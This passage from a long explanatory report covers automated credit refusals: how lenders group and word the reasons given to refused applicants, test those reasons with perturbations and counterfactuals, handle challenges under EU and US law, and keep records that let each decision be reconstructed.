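| Share of card limits in use today | 0.10 | Card use too high |
| Average share in use, last six months | 0.10 | Card use too high |
| Total unsecured debt | 0.10 | Unsecured balances too high |
| Bankruptcies in the last five years | 0.10 | Recent bankruptcy |

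If the lender reports the top four inputs, the applicant gets four versions of one reason and isn't told about the bankruptcy or the debts. If the lender instead groups the inputs and adds up their Shapley values, late payments get 0.7, card use 0.2, unsecured balances 0.1 and the bankruptcy 0.1, so the notice contains four different reasons. Shapley values keep their meaning when summed, which isn't true of the values from every method.

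A very broad group of inputs, such as "credit history", would come first on nearly every notice because it contains so many of them, and it would be useless to the applicant. FinRegLab warns that careless grouping can obscure how the model works, and recommends that, with very rare exceptions, each input belong to only one reason. Lenders may consider grouping inputs that move together, but that alone doesn't justify combining them. Late payments and high balances often go together, for example, but the applicant needs to know about both.

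Contributions can also cancel out within a group. Suppose card use today adds 0.1 to the risk and average use over six months subtracts 0.1. The group's total is then zero, so card use drops out of the reasons given, even though today's figure may be wrong. To detect this, a lender can check for groups with a small total but a large individual contribution.

### Wording the reasons

FinRegLab suggests replacing "high credit utilization" with "You are using too much of your available credit". Deciding how much detail to give is harder. The reason "90-day delinquencies on mortgage loans" helps someone who has never missed a mortgage payment to spot a mistake. But someone who was late may start paying the mortgage first and neglect other debts, even though missing those payments would hurt the score as much. Some lenders therefore write "recent delinquencies on credit accounts". It may be better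 to keep the general reason and add the particular record behind it, so that the applicant can check the entry without reading it as advice.

A reason should also state the right direction. Some models treat both very low and very high card use as riskier than moderate use, so "Credit usage too high" would be false for an applicant who scored lower for hardly using credit. If a single reason code covers both cases, the lender should have the software choose the wording from the applicant's own figures, or constrain the model so that predicted risk moves in only one direction as card use rises. The constraint makes the reasons simpler but may make the model less accurate.

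Ratios cause a similar problem. An applicant who reads "unacceptable debt-to-income ratio" doesn't know whether to check the debts, which came from the bureau, or the income, which came from their own form. The lender should say which of the two did more to make the ratio unacceptable and where that figure came from.

A lender must give its principal reasons even when the applicant can't do anything about them, as with a real bankruptcy three years ago. Someone who has never been bankrupt can then see that the lender relied on a mistake. FinRegLab notes that examiners are likely to find that a reason breaks the rules if it is so vague that the recipient would struggle to see whether there had been an error. Any lender can test for this cheaply by asking a few people outside the company to read a notice and say which record they would check.

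### Testing whether the reasons are true

FinRegLab describes a perturbation test, which checks the reasons given to a refused applicant by changing the data. The lender takes one reason from the applicant's notice, replaces all the inputs behind it with those of a real applicant picked at random from among the best ones, and runs the model again. If the reason was accurate, the estimated risk should fall and the reason should drop down the list. The lender repeats this with several such applicants, averages the change, and goes on to the next reason.

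In the example with eight inputs, the test sets all four late-payment inputs to zero. The late-payment reason disappears, leaving card use at 0.23, unsecured balances at 0.12 and the bankruptcy at 0.11. Replacing the whole group is more realistic than changing one input, because anyone with a late payment in the last 30 days also has one in the last 90. Taking the new values from one real person also keeps them consistent.

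The lender should run the same test on reasons left off the notice. If changing the sixth reason on the list improves the score more than changing the second, something is wrong with the ranking. If the invented lender tested four reasons for each of 1,000 refused applicants, with 20 replacements each time, it would run the model 80,000 times, which is less than a year's ordinary use.

FinRegLab acknowledges that the test doesn't provide "perfect ground truth", because several inputs can express the same risk and inputs in different groups can be related. The test and the Shapley values also measure slightly different things. For the kitchen applicant, replacing the card use lowers the risk by 10 points, replacing the late payment by 8, and replacing the short history by 4. These add up to 22, although the applicant is only 16 points above the typical approved applicant, because the test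 counts the interaction between card use and the late payment twice.

The two methods give the same order in this case, but they don't always. Suppose two inputs add 10 points to the risk only when both are present, while a third always adds 8. The Shapley values are 5, 5 and 8, so the third input ranks first. In the test it ranks last, because removing either of the other two lowers the risk by 10. Neither ranking is a mistake. In such cases, the lender should probably report the two interacting inputs as a single reason, such as late payments on a card that is near its limit.

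A model can also pass the test when its data is wrong. The test checks whether the reasons match the model, so it won't detect, for example, that the bureau attached someone else's late payment to the applicant's file.

### What would have changed the answer

A counterfactual explanation is a different kind of reason, in line with the CJEU's suggestion about changes in the data. It tells the applicant the smallest change that would have led to a different result, such as "we would have approved you if your card balance had been 200 lower".

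Contributions and counterfactuals often disagree because contributions measure how far an applicant is from a typical approved applicant, while counterfactuals measure how far they are from the cut-off. The kitchen applicant's risk is 16 points above a typical approved applicant's but only 2 points above the cut-off. High card use contributes most, yet correcting any one of the three factors would have been enough. Even a longer credit history, which contributes least, would have lowered the risk to 18%, and the lender would have approved the loan. For an applicant with a 50% risk, there may be no single change that would lead to approval, although the contributions still have a clear order.

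The lender can choose among several true counterfactuals, which worries Langenbucher and Bauer. Only the lender can run the model, and it can pick the examples that make its decision look best. The invented lender could truthfully tell the applicant that they would have got the loan with a longer credit history. The applicant would probably accept that and not pursue the matter.

Contributions are better than counterfactuals for correcting data, provided the lender shows the data as well as the label. If the bank never reported the card's limit, as in the first section's example, the model calculates card use of 90% instead of 18%. A reason based on contributions would show the applicant the 90% figure, which they know is false. With the counterfactual about a balance 200 lower, they might instead pay off 200, apply again and get the loan, while the wrong entry stays in the file for the next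 lender.

Counterfactuals are more useful once the applicant has found something to dispute. Someone who believes the late payment was the bank's fault wants to know whether winning that argument would change the decision. Here it would, because without the late payment the risk would have been 14%. If it didn't, the applicant could drop the dispute or look for other evidence.

Lenders should give the ranked reasons and attach a counterfactual to each, so that they cannot choose a convenient one. Langenbucher and Bauer propose a neutral body, probably a public one, that could see the model and produce standard explanations. Data protection authorities can already demand the information they need from a lender, but they usually investigate only after a complaint. Until a neutral body exists, a regulator could check a lender's explanations by asking the lender to run the counterfactuals for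 a sample of refusals in front of the regulator's staff.

Langenbucher and Bauer think that explanations of single decisions usually don't allow anyone to reconstruct the model, though lenders may object that giving reasons reveals it. Lenders may also object that applicants will game the system, and some will, for example by paying off a credit card for one day before applying. If a one-day payment can distort the model's result, the lender should fix that weakness in the model.

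A counterfactual can also mislead the applicant if it sounds like a promise. It describes one day's data and one version of the model, and the lender has to say that either may have changed a month later. The lender also shouldn't imply that the suggested change would make the person safer to lend to, since the model has only learned which facts tend to go with repayment.

For the kitchen applicant, a notice along these lines would do the job:

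> We refused your application for 8,000 on 1 December 2026. Our computer system estimated that your chance of falling seriously behind on payments was above the limit we accept. Three facts counted most against you, in this order. First, you appear to be using 90% of your card credit. Your credit bureau file shows a balance of 900 and no card limit, so we used your highest past balance, 1,000, as the limit. With card use typical of the people we approve, we would have approved this application. Second, your file shows a late card payment in August 2026. Without it, we would have approved this application. Third, your oldest credit account is 14 months old. With a credit history as long as is typical of the people we approve, we would have approved this application. We also considered your income and regular expenses, which did not count against you. Bureau records can be incomplete or wrong.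 If any of this is incorrect, you can tell us and a member of staff will look at your application again.

In Ohio the lender would add the bureau's name and contact details and the other notices that federal law requires. The reasons could stay the same in all three places.

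## Handling an applicant's challenge

The applicant for the kitchen loan reads in the notice that they are using 90% of their card credit. They know this is wrong, because the card has a limit of 5,000 and they owe 900. They can now do any of four things, which a lender's staff can easily confuse:

| Action | Who deals with it | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the credit file | The bureau and the bank that supplied the entry | The data that later lenders see, but not this refusal |
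| Ask for reconsideration | The lender, if it is willing | The refusal, as a favour |
| Apply again | The lender's system, as with any application | Nothing about the refusal; it leads to a new decision |
| Contest the decision | A person at the lender, who has to respond | The refusal, as of right |

If an employee tells the applicant to get the file corrected and then apply again, the refusal stands. The second application also adds another credit search to the file, and recent searches can lower the score. An applicant who thinks the refusal was wrong when it was made is contesting it, whether or not they use that word, while one who has since paid off the card and wants another try is applying again. The kitchen applicant should contest the refusal and also correct the file, or the next lender's model will make the same mistake.

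### From the notice to the reply

In the EU, two provisions govern an applicant's challenge: the safeguards in Article 22(3) of the GDPR and the right to a review in Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive. Damar-Blanken and Yücedağ (2026), in *Automated Credit Advice for Retail Customers*, a legal study from a Hamburg research institute, stress that the GDPR's list is a minimum. IAPP's *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings* notes that Article 22 mentions the right to challenge only for decisions based on a contract or on consent. If a lender relies on a national statute instead, it has to look for the safeguards in that statute.

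The lender first has to tell the applicant about the right and the procedure for using it, as Article 18(9) requires. To count as a procedure, a promise that "a member of staff will look at your application again" has to come with a phone number or address and a list of useful documents. Article 43 of the text that the Council of the EU (2023) adopted with the Parliament also prevents consumers from waiving these rights, so a waiver on the application form would have no effect.

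The lender should accept a challenge however the applicant words it, including a message as brief as "My limit is 5,000, not 1,000". Staff should record the date it arrives, because Article 12 of the GDPR generally gives the lender one month to tell the applicant what it has done, with up to two more months for complex or numerous requests.

Next the reviewer checks the data, starting with the exact values the model used. A card statement proves the limit, so the lender needn't wait for the bureau to update its file. Article 18(3) requires the assessment to rest on accurate information that the lender has appropriately verified, so the lender can't properly keep using 90% once it has seen the statement. With card use corrected to 18%, which is about typical of the people the lender approves, the model's estimate falls from 22% to 12%, well below the 20% cut-off. The reviewer should also check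 entries the applicant didn't mention.

The applicant's right to be heard comes from Article 22(3) and Article 18(8)(b). A phone call often works better than a web form because the reviewer can ask questions, though the answers won't always help the applicant. Experts whom Damar-Blanken and Yücedağ interviewed said that human advisers uncover debts customers overlook, such as small instalment plans. If a call turns up a new debt, the reviewer should let the applicant respond to it before deciding.

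Then someone with the power to change the outcome makes a fresh decision. Article 18(8)(c) covers both the assessment of creditworthiness and the decision on the loan. Under the directive's recitals (European Union, 2023), a lender may refuse credit even after a positive assessment, and a review "should not necessarily lead to the granting of credit". But if the lender in the example approves everyone else with a 12% risk, refusing only the person who complained would be very hard to justify.

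Two other parts of Article 18 may make reviewers cautious. A lender may grant credit only if the consumer is likely to meet the obligations. Mittelstand Cafe's *Kreditwürdigkeitsprüfung nach CCD II* (2026) explains that German lenders previously needed only to have no serious doubts about an ordinary consumer loan. The lender also can't later cancel the loan over its own mistake in the assessment, unless the consumer knowingly withheld or falsified information. Neither rule makes the 20% cut-off a legal limit, though. Someone with a 22% risk of serious arrears is still likely to repay, and the lender set the cut-off for commercial reasons.

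Finally, the lender replies with reasons. The reply should answer each point the applicant made, list the data used in the review and explain where the applicant can go next. If the reviewer upholds the refusal and the letter only repeats the original reasons, the applicant can't tell whether anyone considered the challenge.

### Where the applicant can go next

Article 40 of the directive requires member states to provide out-of-court dispute resolution, and the recitals extend this to disputes about creditworthiness assessments before any contract exists. In Britain, people can generally go to the Financial Ombudsman Service once the lender has given its final answer or eight weeks have passed. Applicants can also complain to a data protection authority or go to court.

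A financial regulator may not be able to help with an individual refusal. Austria's regulator, the FMA (2026), gained powers over banks' consumer lending processes on 20 November, but says it is not a court or arbitration body and doesn't decide individual claims. It can act on repeated failures that may affect many consumers, so a complaint may still help later applicants.

The outcome of a court case under Article 22 is uncertain. Damar-Blanken and Yücedağ describe how German courts have split over credit scores. Regional courts in Bayreuth and Bamberg accepted that banks generally give scores a decisive role. Higher regional courts in Nuremberg and Munich wanted proof that the score had decided the particular case. In the Munich case, the decisive reason had been the claimant's proven payment defaults. An applicant can rarely prove what happened inside a bank. The directive's right to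 a review avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how much the score mattered.

### What the law leaves open

Neither provision amounts to a full procedure. The last column of this table is a suggestion for lenders, not a legal requirement:

| Question | GDPR | Consumer Credit Directive | A workable rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| How soon must the lender reply? | Usually one month, under Article 12 | No deadline | Ten working days |
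| How long does the applicant have? | No limit stated | No limit stated | At least six months |
| How does the applicant give a view? | Not stated | Not stated | By phone or in writing, as the applicant prefers |
| How thorough is the review? | Not stated | A "review" of the assessment and the decision | A new decision on corrected data |
| Must the reviewer be new to the case? | Not stated | Not stated | Yes, if a person made the first decision |
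| Which day's facts count? | Not stated | Not stated | The day of the refusal, then today |
| Must the lender give reasons for the result? | Not expressly | Not expressly | Yes, for each point raised |

National law may fill some of these gaps. Austria's new consumer credit act, for instance, gives people an express right to have a person review an algorithmic credit decision, according to Heute's *EU ändert Kreditvergabe in Österreich ab sofort völlig* (2026).

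The standard of review probably affects applicants most. A reviewer could check the first decision only for obvious errors, or decide the application again from the beginning. Article 18(8)(c) seems to fit the second approach better, because checking that the software ran correctly isn't a review of someone's creditworthiness.

Requiring a new reviewer would matter mainly for the 15,000 referrals, where a reviewer who has already refused an applicant would otherwise be judging their own decision. It would matter little for the 30,000 automatic refusals, because no person has decided those cases yet. The invented lender has three reviewers, so it can pass the file to a colleague.

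An applicant may have started a better job since the refusal. If the reviewer considers only the facts on the day of the refusal, the applicant has to apply again and take another credit search. Also considering the facts on the day of the review avoids this, but the lender needs to record which facts changed the answer, since new facts don't show that the original decision was wrong.

### The same refusal in Ohio

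An American applicant who is refused credit because of a credit report starts with the bureau that supplied it. The Fair Credit Reporting Act gives them 60 days to request a free copy. They can dispute any item that is inaccurate or incomplete, and the bureau generally has 30 days to investigate, or up to 45 if the applicant sends more information during that time. The bureau must correct or delete anything it can't verify. The applicant can also ask it to send the correction to lenders that received the report in the past six months.

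None of this obliges the lender to look at the application again. The applicant can ask for reconsideration, and many would get it, but the lender may refuse or tell them to reapply. If the applicant asks, however, Regulation B requires a lender that uses credit history to consider information suggesting that the history doesn't accurately reflect the applicant's creditworthiness. A card statement showing the missing limit should qualify, though a new job is less clearly covered. The rule doesn't expressly require that a person weigh the information or that the lender reopen a refusal.

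| | Ireland | Ohio |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing a wrong file entry | Bureau or lender that holds the data | Bureau, usually within 30 days |
| Second look by the lender | A right | Generally voluntary |
| Evidence from outside the file | The applicant can present it and the reviewer has to consider it | The lender has to consider it, if asked, when it suggests that the credit history is misleading |
| Outside help with the refusal itself | Ombudsman, data protection authority or court | Regulator or court, if the lender broke a rule |

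The American route has the advantage of fixing the data at the source. An Irish lender could approve the kitchen loan but leave the limit missing from the file. A lender in either country should both correct its own decision and report the error to the bureau.

### Five grounds for a challenge

Applicants rarely say what kind of mistake they think the lender made, so the reviewer has to work it out. There are five main possibilities:

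| Ground | Example | What the reviewer does |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong data | The card limit is missing | Corrects the data and reruns the model |
| Missing evidence | The applicant has paid rent on time for ten years | Judges how much the evidence changes the risk |
| Wrong rule | The lender applied a two-year bankruptcy rule to a six-year-old bankruptcy | Removes the rule and decides again |
| Model unfit for this person | The applicant moved from abroad last year and has a short local record | Sets the score aside and assesses income, expenses and foreign records |
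| Unfair criterion | The model lowers scores for people who live in a certain district | Reviews the case without that input and passes the complaint to the model's owners |

Challenges over wrong data or wrong rules are the simplest to handle, because the reviewer can establish the right answer. Challenges over missing evidence need judgment. When the challenge is that the model is unfit, the reviewer needs to know what kinds of borrower were in the sample analysts used to build it, and few reviewers will know this unless the analysts tell them.

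An objection to a criterion is different because the lender may have applied it exactly as intended. A reviewer can't redesign the model for one person, but managers should still answer the complaint, since the same criterion affects other applicants. If health data or information from social networks contributed to a refusal, the lender has to decide again without it, because the directive bans both from these assessments.

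### Why an explanation may not be enough

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that a good explanation usually doesn't let people contest a decision, contrary to a common assumption in research on explaining algorithms. They separate contestability, which starts from the possibility that the decision was wrong, from recourse, which helps people who accept a decision to change their circumstances and get a different one. For example, advice to pay 200 off a card is recourse.

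Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish two senses in which a refusal can be wrong. Suppose 100 people each have a true 22% risk of serious arrears, and the lender refuses anyone above 20%. About 78 of them would have avoided serious arrears, so refusing them was wrong given what they would have done. Freiesleben and colleagues call such decisions normatively contestable. Yet all 100 refusals follow correctly from the lender's own limit on risk. A refusal is epistemically contestable only if the applicant's true data and true risk put them within that limit.

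Ordinary explanations don't establish whether a refusal was correct. Suppose a lender tells an applicant that it would have approved them with a balance 200 lower. The applicant thinks such a small difference shouldn't matter, and let's assume that's right. Then the model has made a mistake about either the applicant or the nearly identical hypothetical person with the lower balance, and the mistake might be approving the hypothetical person. Likewise, an explanation might show that asking for a larger loan improves someone's chances. That would be odd, and probably a flaw in the model, but the refusal could still be correct.

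Freiesleben and colleagues argue that three kinds of evidence do better. The first is incorrect data, if correcting it would reverse the decision. They want applicants to see the data the lender used and to try a limited number of other values in the model. The notice to the kitchen applicant already shows the 90% figure, and a reviewer could try other values during a phone call. So their criticism applies to explanations that cover only the model, and much less to a notice that also shows the applicant's data.

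The second is predictive multiplicity, where equally good models disagree about the same person. Suppose the invented lender builds 20 models from the same data, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random starting point. If 13 refuse the applicant and 7 approve, at least 35% of the models are wrong, whichever answer is right. Freiesleben and colleagues treat such disagreement as grounds for contesting the decision. It seems a much better reason for a careful review than for a reversal, because most of the models still refuse.

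The third is "overruling evidence", information outside the model's inputs that would reverse the decision if the lender considered it. It matters most because it comes closest to showing that this particular person would repay. The argument for considering it rests on the principle of total evidence, which says that people should base their beliefs on everything they know. Freiesleben and colleagues support this with a proof that using more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions, provided the probabilities are exact.

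### Testing the argument on a loan refusal

The proof assumes that a decision rule makes the fewest possible mistakes whatever its threshold, but that is generally true only at a threshold of 50%. Take 200 applicants with a 19% risk each. The lender approves them all, and 38 fall into serious arrears. Suppose new evidence then divides them into 100 people with a 17% risk and 100 with a 21% risk, which is above the lender's threshold. The lender refuses the second group, 79 of whom would have repaid, and 17 of the first group still fall into serious arrears. Wrong decisions have risen from 38 to 96.

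The lender may still be better off, because a 20% risk cut-off makes sense if a bad loan costs about four times what a good one earns. This also holds for challenges to refusals, which can only turn a refusal into an approval. If new evidence shows that a refused applicant's true risk is below 20%, approving them probably corrects a wrong decision.

The harder question is how much evidence is enough. Suppose the kitchen applicant's card use really were 90%, so that the 22% estimate was sound, and they sent proof of ten years' rent paid on time. Suppose too that among people with the same credit data, 80% of those who repay could show such a record, compared with 70% of those who fall into arrears. By Bayes' rule:

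new odds of arrears = old odds × (70% ÷ 80%) = (22 ÷ 78) × 0.875 ≈ 0.247

The rent record lowers the applicant's risk to 19.8%, just low enough to approve the loan. For someone who starts at 50%, the same record lowers the risk only to about 47%. Getting that person below 20% would take evidence more than four times as common among people who repay as among people who default. Modest evidence can therefore change the decision for an applicant near the cut-off, but it makes little difference for one far from it.

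A lender rarely knows the 70% and 80%. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that lenders typically can't calculate how arbitrary new evidence would change a decision, so applicants have to make the case themselves and the parties negotiate. That favours people who argue well. The reviewer also needs to remember that applicants choose what to send, and someone with a bad rent record won't mention rent. A published list of the evidence the lender accepts would help with both problems. The lender could use its list of permitted grounds for overrides for this, then track the loans it approves this way to learn which kinds of evidence predict repayment.

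### What 180 successful challenges can show

Of the invented lender's 30,000 automatic refusals, applicants challenge 900 and succeed in 180. The 20% success rate describes the people who challenged. To say anything about the other 29,100, the lender needs to know how likely a wrongly refused person is to challenge:

total wrong refusals = 180 ÷ share of wrongly refused people who challenge

This assumes for the moment that reviewers reverse every wrong refusal they see and no others. The same 180 successes are then compatible with very different totals:

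| Share of wrongly refused people who challenge | Total wrong refusals | Wrong refusals nobody challenged | Error rate among the 29,100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 360 | 180 | 0.6% |
| 12% | 1,500 | 1,320 | 4.5% |
| 3% | 6,000 | 5,820 | 20% |
| 2% | 9,000 | 8,820 | 30% |

The 20% figure applies to applicants who did not challenge only if people with a good case are as likely to challenge as people without one. Often they will be more likely to, because they can see the mistake. But someone whose notice is vague may not know they have a good case, and someone used to refusals may not bother to challenge.

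A random sample can narrow this down. In the hypothetical sample of 600 refusals described earlier, reviewers found decisive factual errors in 5%, which implies about 1,500 among all 30,000. On that figure, about one in eight wrongly refused people gets a correction by challenging. This estimate is rough, because some successful challenges rest on evidence that no reviewer could have found in the file.

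The success rate also depends on the reviewers. If they caught only 60% of the wrong refusals among challengers, as they did with the planted errors that hurt applicants, then 300 of the 900 challengers were wrongly refused. Reviewers should do better when an applicant points to the error, but a team that is strict with applicants will still report fewer mistakes than a careful one.

Managers should not treat a falling success rate for challenges as good news or a rising one as bad. Suppose a lender receives 900 challenges, of which 180 succeed. It then writes clearer notices, and challenges rise to 1,500, of which 240 succeed. The success rate drops from 20% to 16%, but 60 more people get the right answer.

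### Who challenges, and whether it is worth the cost

Evidence about challenges to lenders' own decisions is scarce, but American disputes over credit files offer some hints. In a 2012 Federal Trade Commission study, researchers helped 1,001 consumers review their credit reports. About 26% found at least one potentially material error, 21% got a change to a report after disputing it, and about 5% moved to a better risk tier because their score improved. The participants had help that refused applicants don't normally get. The study is old and covers consumers in general, but it suggests that the lack of a dispute is weak evidence that a file is correct.

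A 2021 CFPB analysis of credit files found that disputes were much more common among younger people, people with low scores and people living in mostly Black or Hispanic neighbourhoods. This is some evidence against the concern that mainly educated, confident people will challenge decisions, but those groups may dispute more because they face more errors, not because they find it easier to complain. A lender can check this among its own applicants by comparing challenge rates and success rates across age groups or districts. If one group rarely challenges but usually wins when it does, many of its members with good cases are probably not challenging.

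Workload is a fair objection too. Reviewers spend 600 hours on challenges, which is three hours and 20 minutes for every refusal the lender corrects. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that their proposals would add to this, since the lender would have to build several models and consider whatever evidence people sent. They reply that if a lender can't support real challenges, it may be questionable whether to automate the decision at all. That is too strong if supporting real challenges means meeting all their demands. A lender can show people their data and read their evidence without building 20 models, and those two steps probably correct most of the correctable errors.

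Some applicants will lie or send forged payslips when they challenge a decision. But the lender already has to verify what applicants tell it, and a forged payslip is no more convincing then than in a first application. The directive also lets the lender cancel a loan if the consumer knowingly falsified the information.

The strongest argument for allowing challenges despite these costs is that some errors are visible only to the applicant. Another is dignity, which also applies to the 720 people whose challenges fail. They get to put their case to someone who can overturn the refusal, and they get an answer to the points they raised. That has some value even when the refusal was right, but none if the reviewer just resends the first letter.

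Challenges also help the lender find errors in other applicants' files. Suppose 40 of the 180 successful challenges involve missing card limits from the same bank. The lender can search the 29,100 unchallenged refusals for the same gap, and might find 700 more cases. It doesn't know the true limits, so it asks those applicants for a card statement, corrects the data and reruns the model. If 250 of them then qualify for a loan, the search will have led to more corrected refusals than all 900 challenges did directly. Most of those 250 applicants won't have known there was an error to contest.

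## Keeping records that allow a decision to be reconstructed

The lender can search 29,100 refusals for missing card limits only if it recorded each missing limit, not just the score and the refusal. An audit trail is the stored record that lets someone later rebuild and check a single decision. A person unfamiliar with the case, such as a new employee or a regulator's inspector, should be able to do this without asking anyone who was involved.

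### What to store

The record should hold the applicant's data as they stood at the moment of the decision, with the source of each item. A link to the credit bureau's file is not enough, because the bureau keeps updating it. The record should also give the version number of everything used to reach the decision: the formulas for inputs such as card use, the model, the cut-offs and the lending rules. Finally, it should include the score, the outcome and the reasons exactly as the applicant received them.

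If a person took part in the decision, the lender records who it was, how long they had the file open, what they changed and the reason for any override. If the screen hides the score at first, the lender also records the reviewer's provisional answer from before they saw it. The record also includes any challenge to the decision and its result.

A model usually consists of several files, and a lender can easily save only one of them. *CredWise* (Tiwari, 2026), an academic prototype for assessing credit risk, stores the model, data preparation, calibration, explanation tool and decision threshold separately, then reloads them to check that the outputs are the same. In tests on loans from Lending Club, an American online lender, calibration cut the average gap between predicted and actual default rates from about 29 percentage points to 6. A lender that kept the model but lost the calibration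 could calculate a very different risk for the same person.

For the kitchen applicant in Dublin, supposing that the challenge succeeded, the record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Number 88213, 1 December 2026, 14:06 |
| Product | Personal loan, 36 months, 8,000 requested |
| Approved use | Consumers in Ireland, approval 3 |
| Sources | Application form; bureau file retrieved at 14:05, copy stored |
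| Card data | Balance 900, limit missing, highest past balance 1,000 |
| Card use | 90%, under definition 4 (highest past balance replaces a missing limit) |
| Other main inputs | Late card payment in August 2026; oldest account 14 months |
| Model | Version 5.2, with its calibration and comparison group |
| Output | Risk 22%, score 585 |
| Rules | Set 31: refuse below 600, approve from 700; no separate rule applied |
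| Outcome | Automatic refusal; reviewer: none; override: none |
| Reasons sent | Card use (7 points), late payment (5), short history (4); copy of notice stored |
| Challenge | 2 December: "My limit is 5,000", with card statement |
| Review | Reviewer B, 4 December, 35 minutes; limit corrected to 5,000, card use to 18% |
| New output | Risk 12% |
| Result | Refusal reversed because of wrong data; bureau informed |

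The 90% stays in the record after the correction. If reviewer B had overwritten it with 18%, the file would contain a refusal that nobody could explain and no evidence of the mistake. Corrections should therefore be new entries with a date and a name. The entry "reviewer: none" is deliberate, since a blank could mean either that nobody reviewed the file or that the software failed to log the review. Planted test files need a label in the record as well.

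All of these items should carry the same decision number. In many organisations they sit in different places. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a hypothetical bank that tries to investigate its mortgage chatbot and finds the history scattered across configuration files, development logs and emails.

An experiment with automated trading suggests how much the organisation of files matters. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) gave an AI auditor 44 records of past runs. When the files were sorted by stage and linked to each other, the auditor found all the requested evidence and the researchers could replay all 44 runs. When the same files were unsorted, the auditor found 43% of the evidence and the researchers could replay none of the runs. Trading differs from lending, and a person might have searched the unsorted files more patiently, but an inspector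 with 30 refusals to check in a day would have similar trouble with them.

### How long the law requires

| Rule | What the lender must keep | Period |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 19 and 26(6) | Logs the system generates automatically | Appropriate to the intended purpose, at least six months |
| AI Act, Article 18 | Technical documentation of the system | 10 years after it enters service |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(4) | Assessment procedures and the applicant's financial information | None stated |
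| US Regulation B | Application, information used, notice, reasons, and any written claim that the lender broke the rules | 25 months after the notice; usually 12 for business credit |
| GDPR | Only the personal data the lender needs | No longer than necessary |

The AI Act's retention periods are in *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's copy of the text as amended in July. Builders and users of a system must both keep logs, but only those under their control. Financial institutions covered by EU rules on internal governance keep the logs with their other financial-services records.

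Article 12, one of the postponed high-risk duties, requires the system to be able to produce the logs. In the current text, the list of minimum contents covers only remote biometric identification (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*), so a credit lender has to work out its own list from the purposes of the logs, which include spotting risks and monitoring the system in use.

Technical standards may eventually help. In May, the European standards body CEN sent out a draft on logging, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), for comment. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that neither this draft nor its international counterpart was final.

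A lender can comply with these rules and still keep records that don't help a reviewer. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a bare log may satisfy part of Article 12 and still fail to support the human oversight that Article 14 requires. Keeping logs for six months is also not enough if applicants have six months to challenge a decision, because the lender could delete the log while the reviewer is still working on the case.

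The American rule has a similar gap. CFPB's *§ 1002.12 Record retention* requires lenders to keep records for 25 months, or longer if they learn that they are under investigation or facing a lawsuit. But according to the Federal Register's *Equal Credit Opportunity Regulation B* (2011), people have five years to sue under the equal credit law. Someone could therefore sue in the fourth year, after the lender had deleted the file in full compliance with the rule.

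CFPB's *Comment for 1002.12*, the official commentary, allows a lender that evaluates applications mechanically to keep only the data it entered into the system. It also lets the lender discard copies of notices if it can regenerate the information in time for an examination. A lender shouldn't rely on either allowance, because the applicant's data can't reproduce the score without the model version that was used, and a system that has changed since the refusal may generate a different notice.

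Data protection law, however, limits what these records can contain and how long they can be kept. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) treats rules on deletion as part of record-keeping, citing the GDPR's principles that an organisation should collect no more personal data than it needs and keep it no longer than necessary. The Consumer Credit Directive's article on creditworthiness, *Obligation to assess the creditworthiness of the consumer* (European Parliament and Council, 2023), also limits the assessment to necessary and proportionate information and excludes sensitive data. If an applicant mentions during a challenge that they lost income while in hospital, the reviewer should record the months of lower income and leave out the illness.

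Refused applicants have the strongest case for early deletion, since they have no further dealings with the lender, but they are also the most likely to need the record. A reasonable compromise is for the lender to keep the full record until the country's deadline for bringing a claim passes, and to let only complaints and legal staff open it after the first year. After that deadline, the lender deletes the identity and the source documents and keeps only figures that can't be traced to anyone. Old model versions and rule sets contain little or no personal data, so the lender can keep them for at least as long as the record of any decision made with them.

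### Why the organisation's choices belong in the record

A perfect copy of the data and the model doesn't show why the lender substitutes the highest past balance for a missing credit limit. Somebody chose that formula, perhaps because it was easy to calculate. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) argue that problems with automated decisions often start outside the model, in its purpose or in the assumptions of the people who built it. They propose "reviewability", which means keeping the records needed to assess the whole process, both human and technical.

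Cobbe and colleagues take the idea from English administrative law, the law on decisions by public bodies. Judges there generally ask whether the official considered everything relevant, ignored everything irrelevant and got the facts straight, rather than whether the decision was right. A judge can answer these questions about a credit refusal without understanding the model's mathematics. Cobbe and colleagues claim only that the same broad view would help in reviewing private companies' decisions, not that the companies should meet the same legal standards.

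Their framework divides the process into commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation. At the invented lender, the commissioning records would explain why managers wanted the model and which loan it was for. The model-building records would cover the choice of a 12-month window for arrears, the sample of old accounts and the alternatives that analysts tried and dropped. The decision-making records would include staff manuals and training, and the investigation records would include audits, their results and anything the lender disclosed to outsiders. The minutes of the meeting that set the cut-off at 600 matter to more applicants than any single applicant's file.

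Cobbe and colleagues stress that records must capture what actually happened, because daily practice tends to drift from the procedure. If reviewers are short-staffed and spend less time on each referral, only a log of actual review times will show it.

Outside suppliers can also create gaps in the records. In an Australian case, someone couldn't find out how an automated system had calculated a rent subsidy because a third party owned the system. When a lender buys a score, the contract should give the lender a right to the supplier's records.

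Recording everything would be a mistake because it creates privacy risks and makes the useful parts hard to find. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that records should be relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to their likely readers. They didn't test their framework at a lender, so it is better evidence of what to consider than of what works. The framework does address a weakness of technical logs, which can prove that the software followed a rule but not that the rule was sensible.

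### The replay test

A lender can check whether its records are complete with a replay test, which takes a sample of stored decisions and runs each one again with the stored data, model and rules. Someone who didn't build the system should run the test, working only from the records. The same data should give the same score, so the lender can look for the cause of any mismatch.

The tester first recalculates the inputs from the stored bureau file and form, then the score, then the outcome, then the reasons, and compares each with the record. The step at which the first difference appears narrows down the cause:

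| First difference | Typical cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | The system fetched a fresh bureau file | Store the file as received |
| Calculated input | Someone changed a definition, such as whether card use includes closed accounts | Give each definition a version number |
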